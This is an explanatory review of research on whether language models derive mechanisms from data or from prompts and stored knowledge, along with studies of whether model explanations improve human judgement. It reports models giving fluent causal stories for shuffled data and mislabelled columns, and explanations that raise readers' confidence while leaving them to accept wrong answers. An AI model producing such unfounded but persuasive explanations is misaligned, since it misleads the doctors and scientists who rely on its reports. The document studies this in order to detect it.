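Scientists may give a language model a table of measurements with some background on the field, and ask what process produced the numbers. The background can suggest which relations to try, leaving the model to choose between them using the data. Or it can supply the answer, in which case the model would propose the same mechanism whatever the measurements were.

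A mechanism inferred from the data can look identical to one taken from the prompt. *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) presents MARICL, a system that uses language models to write formulas that correct a simpler model's errors. For a table of zoo animals, it raised an animal's "mammal" score by a multiple of *hair × milk × (1 − eggs)*. This product is 1 for a hairy animal that gives milk and lays no eggs, and 0 for any other. The formula fits the table, but it also matches what schools teach about mammals, and Rezaei and Krishnan accept that the language model's stored knowledge probably contributed.

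### How MARICL builds a formula

MARICL starts with a conventional base model, such as linear regression. The software subtracts the base model's predictions from the true values and selects the training examples with the largest errors. A language model processes these examples, along with the variable names and any background the user supplies, and proposes a relation missing from the base model. A second call turns the proposal into a formula and a short explanation. The software then tests the formula, gives the language model the cases where it still fails, and prompts it for a critique and a revision, up to ten times.

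After training, an ordinary program computes the formulas without the language model. They are therefore an exact account of how the system corrects its predictions, much like a symbolic reasoner's steps, but they may describe the world incorrectly.

The paper's main example is predicting the yield of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a test tube from cell extract and added reagents. In one reaction, with all quantities scaled from 0 to 1, NAD (a molecule involved in energy supply) is at 0.8, spermidine (which stimulates protein production) is at 0.7, and folinic acid is at 0.3. The true yield is 0.72, but linear regression predicts 0.58, which is 0.14 too low.

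The worst errors came from reactions with high NAD and spermidine, so the language model proposed that the two reinforce each other:

*0.5 × NAD × spermidine = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28*

Reactions with a lot of folinic acid still had large errors. The critique suggested that the benefit of folinic acid levels off, and the revised formula added a term for this:

*0.28 + (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.4675*

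This is more than three times the correction needed. But the system had also learned a second correction, for reactions low in another reagent. It weights the two by their accuracy on the training data and by how close the new reaction is to the examples behind each. The first gets a weight of 0.28 and the second 0.72, although the second adds nothing in this case:

*0.58 + 0.28 × 0.4675 + 0.72 × 0 = 0.711*

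The prediction is within 0.009 of the true yield, but much of that accuracy comes from the weighting. With only the first correction, its weight would have been 1 and the prediction about 1.05, which is outside the scale. The example also uses a simpler weighting than the paper's main results, and with the main weighting the same figures would give about 0.66. A biochemist can read the formula as a claim about which reagents act together, but shouldn't read its coefficients as the sizes of their effects.

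Across the dataset, the corrections raised R², the share of variation in yield that the predictions account for, from 0.412 to 0.648. A language model that predicted yields directly from examples reached 0.35.

### Taking away the background and the names

Removing the background from the prompt lowered performance by only 2.3 to 3.5 points, and MARICL still produced the same main kind of correction. This test has the same weakness as deleting the metformin rule, because the reagents' names stayed in the prompt and a model that has learned biochemistry can use what it learned about NAD without the background.

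Rezaei and Krishnan therefore replaced the names with labels such as "feat_0". In a further test they also removed the background and used a much smaller language model, Llama-3-8B. In another, they kept the real names but attached them to the wrong columns. The table gives the results for protein yield, where the gain is the improvement over linear regression.

| What the language model received | R² | Share of the gain kept |
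|---|---|---|
| Correct names and background | 0.648 | 100% |
| Anonymous names | 0.571 | 67% |
| Anonymous names, no background, smaller model | 0.527 | 49% |
| Shuffled names | 0.487 | 32% |

On a second dataset, about the progression of diabetes, 69% of the gain remained when the variables had anonymous names, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing what the variables were. The other 31% is harder to interpret, because correct names could have led the model to a relation that the data also support, which would be a legitimate use of domain knowledge.

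Anonymous column names also prevent the model from giving a biochemical explanation. It can report that two columns reinforce each other, but not that polyamines stimulate translation. A biochemist could run the search with anonymous names and restore the real ones afterwards. The real names then could not have suggested the relation, and the biochemist would know that any explanation was added after the relation was found.

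A model could still identify a dataset from its numbers, since it may have seen a well-known public table in training. Invented data avoid this problem.

### A planted answer

In a planted-ground-truth test, researchers generate data from a formula they made up and check whether the method finds it. Rezaei and Krishnan generated 1,000 rows with six variables. One hidden term depended on the product of the second and fifth variables, and another on the fourth. They stated in the prompt that "no domain knowledge applies". MARICL recovered the hidden terms and raised R² from 0.370 to 0.914, averaged over two runs. XGBoost, a strong conventional method, averaged 0.787.

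An earlier version of the paper used a different formula, whose main hidden term depended on the first and third variables. But MARICL's prompts include sample formulas that use the first three variables. In the revised test, Rezaei and Krishnan chose hidden terms that didn't appear in any of the samples, so the model couldn't get them from the prompt.

This is good evidence that the method can find a relation from data alone. It is weaker evidence about the protein formula, because this test used Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than the one that produced the main results. Rezaei and Krishnan started five runs but stopped after two had finished, citing time and usage.

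### The same story under shuffled names

The run with shuffled names is a permutation control. The measurements stayed the same, but most names were now wrong, so a biochemical explanation based on them would be wrong too. R² was lower with these misleading names than with anonymous names, which carried no domain knowledge.

In one run, the language model took its biochemistry from the column labels, which were wrong. It gave the explanation "NAD-spermidine cofactor synergy + folinic acid saturation", as it had with the correct names. The column labelled NAD held folinic acid, the one labelled spermidine held HEPES (a substance that keeps acidity stable), and the one labelled folinic acid held NAD.

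Here the explanation clearly came from the prompt. The original explanation could still be true, since the data may well match the textbook when the names are right. But a biochemist can't treat an explanation's fluency as a sign that the data support it.

Rezaei and Krishnan then tested whether language models acting as judges could detect the problem. Three models rated corrections from 1 to 5 without being told which method had produced them. The average rating for plausibility within the field fell from 3.9 for ordinary corrections to 2.4 for those with shuffled names, while readability fell only from 4.3 to 4.2. The comparison is a little uneven because the ordinary corrections came from eight datasets, while the ten shuffled ones came only from the protein data.

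In a larger set of 100 shuffled corrections, two human raters flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true variables, while individual language models flagged between 55 and 69. The raters were not experts in the field, and they may have been too suspicious, since only three of the five original shuffled runs had produced an inconsistent explanation. The audit doesn't report how often the raters flagged correctly named corrections, so it can't show how well they separated good explanations from bad ones.

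It also tests an easier problem than the one scientists face. A rater can catch a shuffled name by comparing the explanation with the true variables. Scientists normally have the right names already, so checking the names won't help them detect an explanation that fits those names but that the measurements don't support.

### The shape that the prompt asks for

A prompt can also influence the mechanism a model infers without mentioning the field. MARICL's instructions require every formula to include a nonlinear term and an interaction between variables. Their first example of a nonlinear term is saturation, where an effect levels off. They also tell the model to prefer causal words such as "inhibits" and "synergizes" to statistical ones.

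Saturation appears in many of the formulas. In MARICL's formulas, effects level off for folinic acid on protein yield, a protein's length on enzyme activity, grades on a pupil's social group, and capital gains on income. The income formula applies the same curve to "relationship", a code for a person's place in a household. A curve that levels off is believable for a reagent but has no clear meaning for a code. This shape is more likely to have come from the prompt than from five separate discoveries in the data.

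Rezaei and Krishnan tested how much these instructions mattered by allowing any structure, including none. R² fell only from 0.648 to 0.634, and the product of NAD and spermidine appeared in four of five runs instead of all five. When they shuffled the yields to remove any real relation, the product appeared in no runs. They conclude that it comes largely from the data.

When the yields were shuffled, the names alone no longer led the model to the product, which supports that conclusion. But when the names were shuffled, the model proposed the same pair even though the columns held other reagents. The most likely explanation is that the names make the model favour this pair, as long as the data contain some pattern the model can attribute to it.

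With shuffled yields and the standard prompt, MARICL still wrote formulas, and eight of ten passed its filter for unreliable corrections. They didn't meaningfully improve the predictions, but a reader would have seen eight explanations of shuffled data. When one added sentence let the model decline, it did so in four of five runs on shuffled yields and in none on the real ones, and the filter removed the two remaining formulas. Anyone who asks a language model for a mechanism can add such a sentence.

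The revised version changes "Mechanism Inference" in the paper's subtitle to "Mechanism Hypotheses". Its text is also more careful. The first version stated that the term for a protein's length captures how an enzyme binds the substance it acts on. The revised version points out that length is not the concentration of such a substance, and that only the shape of the curve is the same. "Hypotheses" is the better word because the controls show that the formulas carry information from the data, but they don't confirm the explanations.

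### Formulas that transfer to other batches

Rezaei and Krishnan also tested whether formulas learned from one experimental batch worked on eight others without retraining. Four new batches used the original reagent recipe and four used a different one. The researchers paired each of 37 training runs with each new batch. The formulas improved predictions in 95.3% of pairs with the same recipe and 2.7% of pairs with a different one. In the first version of their paper, they called this "direct evidence of mechanistic generalization".

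The difference is large, but the 95.3% depends on some favourable choices. The 37 runs were the ones, out of 64, that improved predictions on their own batch. With all 64, the rates were 71.1% and 5.1%. The test that produced the 95.3% also averages the output of two formulas and blends it equally with the base model's prediction. A single formula used alone succeeded in 51.7% of pairs with the same recipe and 8.8% with the other.

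These results make it unlikely that the formulas only describe noise in one batch. They can't show whether the relation came from the data or the prompt, because a formula copied from a textbook would also transfer to any batch where the textbook is right. They also don't establish a mechanism. Two methods that use no language model showed the same split between recipes, though with less success within a recipe. NAD and spermidine are also the same molecules under either recipe, so a formula that captured their chemistry might be expected to keep some of its predictive value. A more cautious interpretation is that the formulas describe how yield varies within the range of one recipe.

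### A deliberately inaccurate ruleset

In *Causality by Abstraction*, Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026) try to keep domain knowledge out of the prompt from the start. Their system, ruleXplain, derives rules from a simulator, a program that computes an output such as daily infections from inputs such as testing rates. It first searches for different inputs that lead to nearly the same output. GPT-4.1 receives a few representative examples, with the variables called *X* and *Y*, and writes rules that link trends in the inputs to later phases of the output. It then uses the rules to create new inputs. The simulator runs on these inputs, and the model revises the rules if the output is too far from the target.

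In the epidemic simulator, the first rule links a low rate of testing people with symptoms, and a slowly rising rate of testing people without them, to the initial growth in infections:

*Low(X_s) and SlowRise(X_a) during days 0–14 → InitialGrowth(Y) during days 15–29*

The prompt supplies much of the rule, though it contains no epidemiology. It includes whether the relation is direct or inverse, a note that effects may be delayed, and the seven trends and five phases that the model may use. Its sample table also begins with a rule about a low first input and a slowly rising second one, the same pair of trends as in the rule above. The model may have found this pair in the data or copied it from the sample. Testing a sample with different trends would help settle which.

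Biswas and colleagues then gave the model a deliberately inaccurate ruleset. The first rule, for instance, now linked initial growth to a sharp spike in one input and a low level of the other. They used both rulesets to create inputs for two new target outputs. With the inaccurate rules, the simulated infections matched the targets much less closely in timing and size, although the paper shows this only in graphs.

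This test with counterfactual rules shows that the rules affected the inputs the model created, but it doesn't show where the original rules came from. A fairer comparison would include rules written with the same prompt but without the data, or with the outputs shuffled. If those rules worked as well as the originals, the prompt would have been enough.

A good match with the target also can't identify one set of rules, because ruleXplain depends on finding many different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even when the model had no rules or examples, infections peaked and declined at about the right times. Biswas and colleagues suspect this timing comes from settings they held constant, such as the infection rate. They acknowledge that they are not trying to recover the simulator's true rules.

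### Equations that the prompt already contains

In physics, researchers can compare an inferred formula with a known law. Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits the data, often by repeatedly combining and altering candidates. Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2025), in *Knowledge Integration for Physics-informed Symbolic Regression Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, had a language model score each candidate during the search. The search minimizes

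*L = w₁e + w₂s + w₃c*

where *e* is the error on the data, *s* is the size of the formula, and *c* is a penalty based on the model's scores for consistent units, simplicity and physical realism. The *w*s set the importance of each part.

The experiment tested three small language models with three search programs on simulated data from a falling ball, a spring and a fading wave. Eight versions of the prompt gave the language model different information. The table averages each version's results over the nine combinations of model and program. A score of 1 means the formula has the same structure as the true one.

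| Information added to the prompt | Average structural score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| Descriptions of the variables | 0.94 |
| Description of the experiment | 0.95 |
| The true equation | 0.97 |
| Both descriptions | 1.00 |
| The true equation with one or both descriptions | 1.00 |

Taskin and colleagues conclude that more informative prompts improve performance. But four of the eight prompts contained the true equation, so success with those four can't count as discovery. The formula still had to fit the data, but the language model could score candidates higher for resembling the equation in the prompt.

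Taskin and colleagues recommend the prompt with both descriptions but no equation. It may have narrowed the search by helping the model reject formulas with inconsistent units. It could also have helped the model recognize a textbook problem whose answer it already knew. The speed of a ball dropped from a height *h* is √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and most physics texts include this formula. Even the prompt with no added information included a standard equation of motion under gravity as an example of a good formula.

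Some of the published figures are also puzzling. All four prompts with a perfect structural score have identical errors in all nine combinations, which is surprising for separate searches on noisy data. The results for the prompt with no added information are supposed to be averages over three physical systems, but they match the results for the falling ball alone. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

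A false equation in the prompt would test the data's influence better than a true one. If the prompt gave the ball's speed as √(3*gh*) and the search still returned √(2*gh*), the data would have outweighed the prompt. Testing with an invented law would show whether the descriptions help when the model has no known law to recall. Taskin and colleagues also had no experts check the language models' scores, and they acknowledge that the scores may reflect something as simple as a formula's length.

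### Controls for a new case

Suppose a hospital gives a language model the records of several hundred patients on metformin and asks why some of them feel sick. The model answers that poor kidney function, shown by a low eGFR, lets the drug accumulate and raises lactate, an acid in the blood. A model could write this without looking at the records. The hospital can rerun the request with one change at a time:

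| Change | Result if the data are the source | Result if the prompt or stored knowledge is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all names with neutral labels | The same columns remain linked | The link disappears |
| Swap the labels "eGFR" and "age" | The link follows the eGFR values, now labelled "age" | The link stays with the label "eGFR" |
| Shuffle the lactate values among patients | The model reports no link to lactate | The model gives the same account |
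| Add an invented variable that affects lactate | The model finds it | The model overlooks it |
| State a false mechanism in the prompt | The model points out that the records contradict it | The model repeats it |

Swapping labels is especially informative because the model's answer should differ depending on whether it comes from the data or from the prompt. Results with neutral labels are more ambiguous, since a link that disappears may be real but too weak for the model to find without a hint. The hospital should repeat each run several times and let the model answer that it sees no mechanism. Otherwise, the model may describe a mechanism only because the prompt required one, and the hospital may mistake it for one the model found in the data.

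A link that passes all these tests may still not be causal. For example, pneumonia patients with asthma did have a lower risk of death in the hospital data, and a model could have found that link whatever labels the variables had.

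## Whether readers understand and judge the output better

A hospital may care more about what its doctors do after reading an explanation than about where the explanation came from. Researchers can measure an explanation's effect by comparing the decisions people make with and without it.

### Outcomes and ratings

One outcome is simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's answer to a new case. Suppose a doctor reads that the model refused metformin because an eGFR of 25 is below the limit of 30, and then has to predict its answer for a patient with an eGFR of 40. The explanation suggests "yes". But the model may have learned the FDA's advice against starting the drug between 30 and 45, and answer "no". The explanation would then have made the doctor's prediction worse. The benefit is a difference:

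*gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it*

The case has to be new because a written explanation can leak the answer the reader is supposed to predict (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

Another outcome is whether readers catch wrong answers without rejecting right ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often doctors who were wrong at first switch to the model's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often doctors who were right at first keep their answer when the model is wrong. Someone who relied on the model only when it was right would score 100% on both.

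Ratings of clarity or trust don't measure whether readers understand an output or judge it better. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared OpenAI's o3 with and without tools such as literature search. They preferred the reasoning that used tools in 84% of 315 cases. They also ranked the final answers, partly by whether they would adopt a recommendation without extensively checking it against the literature. A wrong answer could meet that criterion if it was persuasive, and the physicians did rank some wrong answers first.

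### Predicting the model's next answer

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of each question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When the change reversed an assumption in the question, they were right only 40% of the time even with the explanation, which is worse than guessing.

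The volunteers' notes suggest that they did best when an explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the changed question. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A rule in a prompt is the first kind of criterion, so it could help if the model also applies it to the next case.

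Some researchers use language models in place of human readers, but the results may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and those of a stronger one by about 15. A model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models as readers and found that ordinary explanations did not help them. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

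### Catching wrong answers

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
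| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved accuracy, while the explanation only increased confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

Explanations did much better when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other people logic questions from the law-school admission test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, which still left more than half uncorrected. The explanations may have helped because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check them. A stated rule could similarly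 help a doctor check the step it covers.

The largest experiment with medical experts, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. Some had no help. Others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. The list imitates a doctor's differential diagnosis, but it raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, which was not significant.

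When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasons were correct. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the bare diagnosis, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so some of the benefit of this format probably came from better advice. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although this comparison left out cases where help could have mattered more.

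Chanda and colleagues tested a system that comes closer to putting domain knowledge in a prompt. It retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, gives them to a language model, and displays them as citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, saw the system's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

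| Physician's decision | A citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the system's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the system was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer that seemed unsupported, so the citations may have worked as a check. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The experiment doesn't show that the citations caused either result, because no group saw the answers without them. Physicians who were already convinced by an answer might also have judged its support more generously.

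### Explanations that use experts' considerations

Experiments with doctors are slow and expensive, so some researchers score the explanations instead. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measures expert alignment, or how much an explanation relies on the considerations an expert would use for the same task.

They separate expert alignment from plausibility and faithfulness with an example about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model correctly predicts that a patient is at high risk, and explains that the patient is 37, has high glucose and low blood pressure, and seems distressed. This explanation could convince most readers, and it could be faithful if the model used those facts. But it has low expert alignment, because a clinician would look for advanced age and low blood pressure and give little weight to glucose or distress. An explanation that lists the textbook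 signs would score well even if it were unfaithful.

The benchmark covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, with 100 examples each. For each task, OpenAI's o3 drafted a list of criteria from the literature and one expert corrected it. To score an explanation, GPT-4o splits it into single claims and removes any that are irrelevant or that the input doesn't support. Each remaining claim gets 1 if it completely matches a criterion, 0.5 if it partially matches one and 0 if it matches none. The final score is the average over all claims, with removed claims counted as 0.

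With an ordinary prompt, most scores for four models from 2024 were between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest was 0.21, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on finding safe places to cut in gall-bladder surgery, and the highest was 0.73, for GPT-4o on classifying supernovae and similar objects. The filter removes 28% of claims on average, so an average score of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.7 for the claims that remain.

Prompting the models to reason step by step, question their own reasoning or split the task into smaller questions didn't consistently help. GPT-4o's score on sepsis rose from 0.535 to at most 0.553, but splitting the task lowered its score on recognising emotions from 0.494 to 0.439. Expert alignment was only weakly related to accuracy. Havaldar and colleagues infer that high-performing models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning, but the scores measure only what the models wrote, so they can't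 establish that.

These prompts changed the style of reasoning, and the comparison did not test whether supplying the experts' criteria helps. Supplying them would probably raise the scores, because a model could copy the criteria into its explanation, as the language model in E-MDD repeated the evidence in its prompt. Havaldar and colleagues leave to future work the separate question of whether people would become better at judging the predictions.

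### A placebo for the prompt

Adding domain knowledge to a prompt may help for reasons that don't depend on the field, such as making the prompt longer, asking for a careful answer or giving good general advice. The prompt therefore needs to be compared with a placebo prompt, which keeps as many of these features as possible but leaves out the field's knowledge. Drug trials use placebo pills for a similar reason, because taking any pill can affect how patients feel.

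Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, ran a comparison of this kind on maths tutoring. GPT-4o read 320 conversations showing how novice and expert tutors responded to pupils' mistakes, and wrote a guide to the steps that experts follow. With this guide in its prompt, GPT-4o responded to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It also scored the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The researchers then replaced the maths guide with others:

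| Alternative in the prompt | Advantage of the maths guide in average score |
|---|---|
| No guide | 0.72 |
| Two guides to correcting students in any subject | Not significant |
| Two guides for writing tutors | 0.59 and 0.26 |
| The writing guides with maths terms swapped in | 0.39 and 0.21 |

The general guides did about as well overall as the maths guide, so most of its gain over no guide can't be credited to expertise specific to teaching maths. Replacing words such as "writing" with "problem-solving" in the writing guide also narrowed its gap with the maths guide slightly, although the advice was still about writing.

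The maths guide beat the general guides on usefulness by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but one general guide beat it on caring by 0.31, which helped to cancel out that advantage. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o search all 420 training conversations, the resulting maths guide significantly outscored every alternative. The general guides are also a more demanding control than a placebo, because they contain real knowledge about teaching.

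In another part of the study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths wrote their own responses. The maths guide closed the 0.84-point gap between their average score and the experts'. Its advice was to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, and about 60% of their responses began with something like "Great job". This part had no placebo guide, so general advice to be kind might have worked just as well.

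Cho and colleagues measured the quality of the responses, not how well readers could judge them. A study of readers would need the same control, because doctors who catch errors in a model's explanations when the prompt contains a hospital's rules might catch just as many when it contains general advice of the same length.

### Familiar terms

Psychology gives reason to expect that familiar terms will make readers more confident, whether or not their judgement improves. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty biases that could affect how people read rules that a computer has learned from data. It points out that someone who finds a rule plausible may still have misunderstood it.

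One of these is the recognition heuristic, which leads people to favour what they recognise. When people had to choose the larger of two cities and had heard of only one, the typical person chose that one 93% of the time. Another is the reiteration effect, in which people find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. A doctor who types the metformin limit into a prompt, then reads it in the model's reasoning and again in the answer, has seen it three times but has no more evidence for it than before.

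Extra information can also impress people without helping them. In a betting experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, people who knew the players' names gave too little weight to the statistics. The experimenters concluded that more knowledge can lower accuracy while raising confidence. In other work, medical experts found rules more plausible when they came with patient characteristics that were not part of the rules. Kliegr and colleagues take most of these findings from general psychology and call for experiments on rules themselves.

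Recognizing a city's name can also be a good guide to its size, since larger cities appear more often in the news. In defense of domain knowledge, one can argue that experts who are familiar with a term also know how it should behave. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, argue that explanations work better when they refer to concepts the user knows. For example, a cardiologist can object to a misread heart rate but has no basis for objecting to "dimension 219".

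Some evidence supports this reply. The physicians who audited GPT-4's diagnostic rationales found errors more often when the diagnosis was wrong, and raters with no special expertise flagged most of the explanations built on shuffled labels. But expertise doesn't reliably protect a reader from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions used the standard categories for rating mammograms, which these radiologists already knew.
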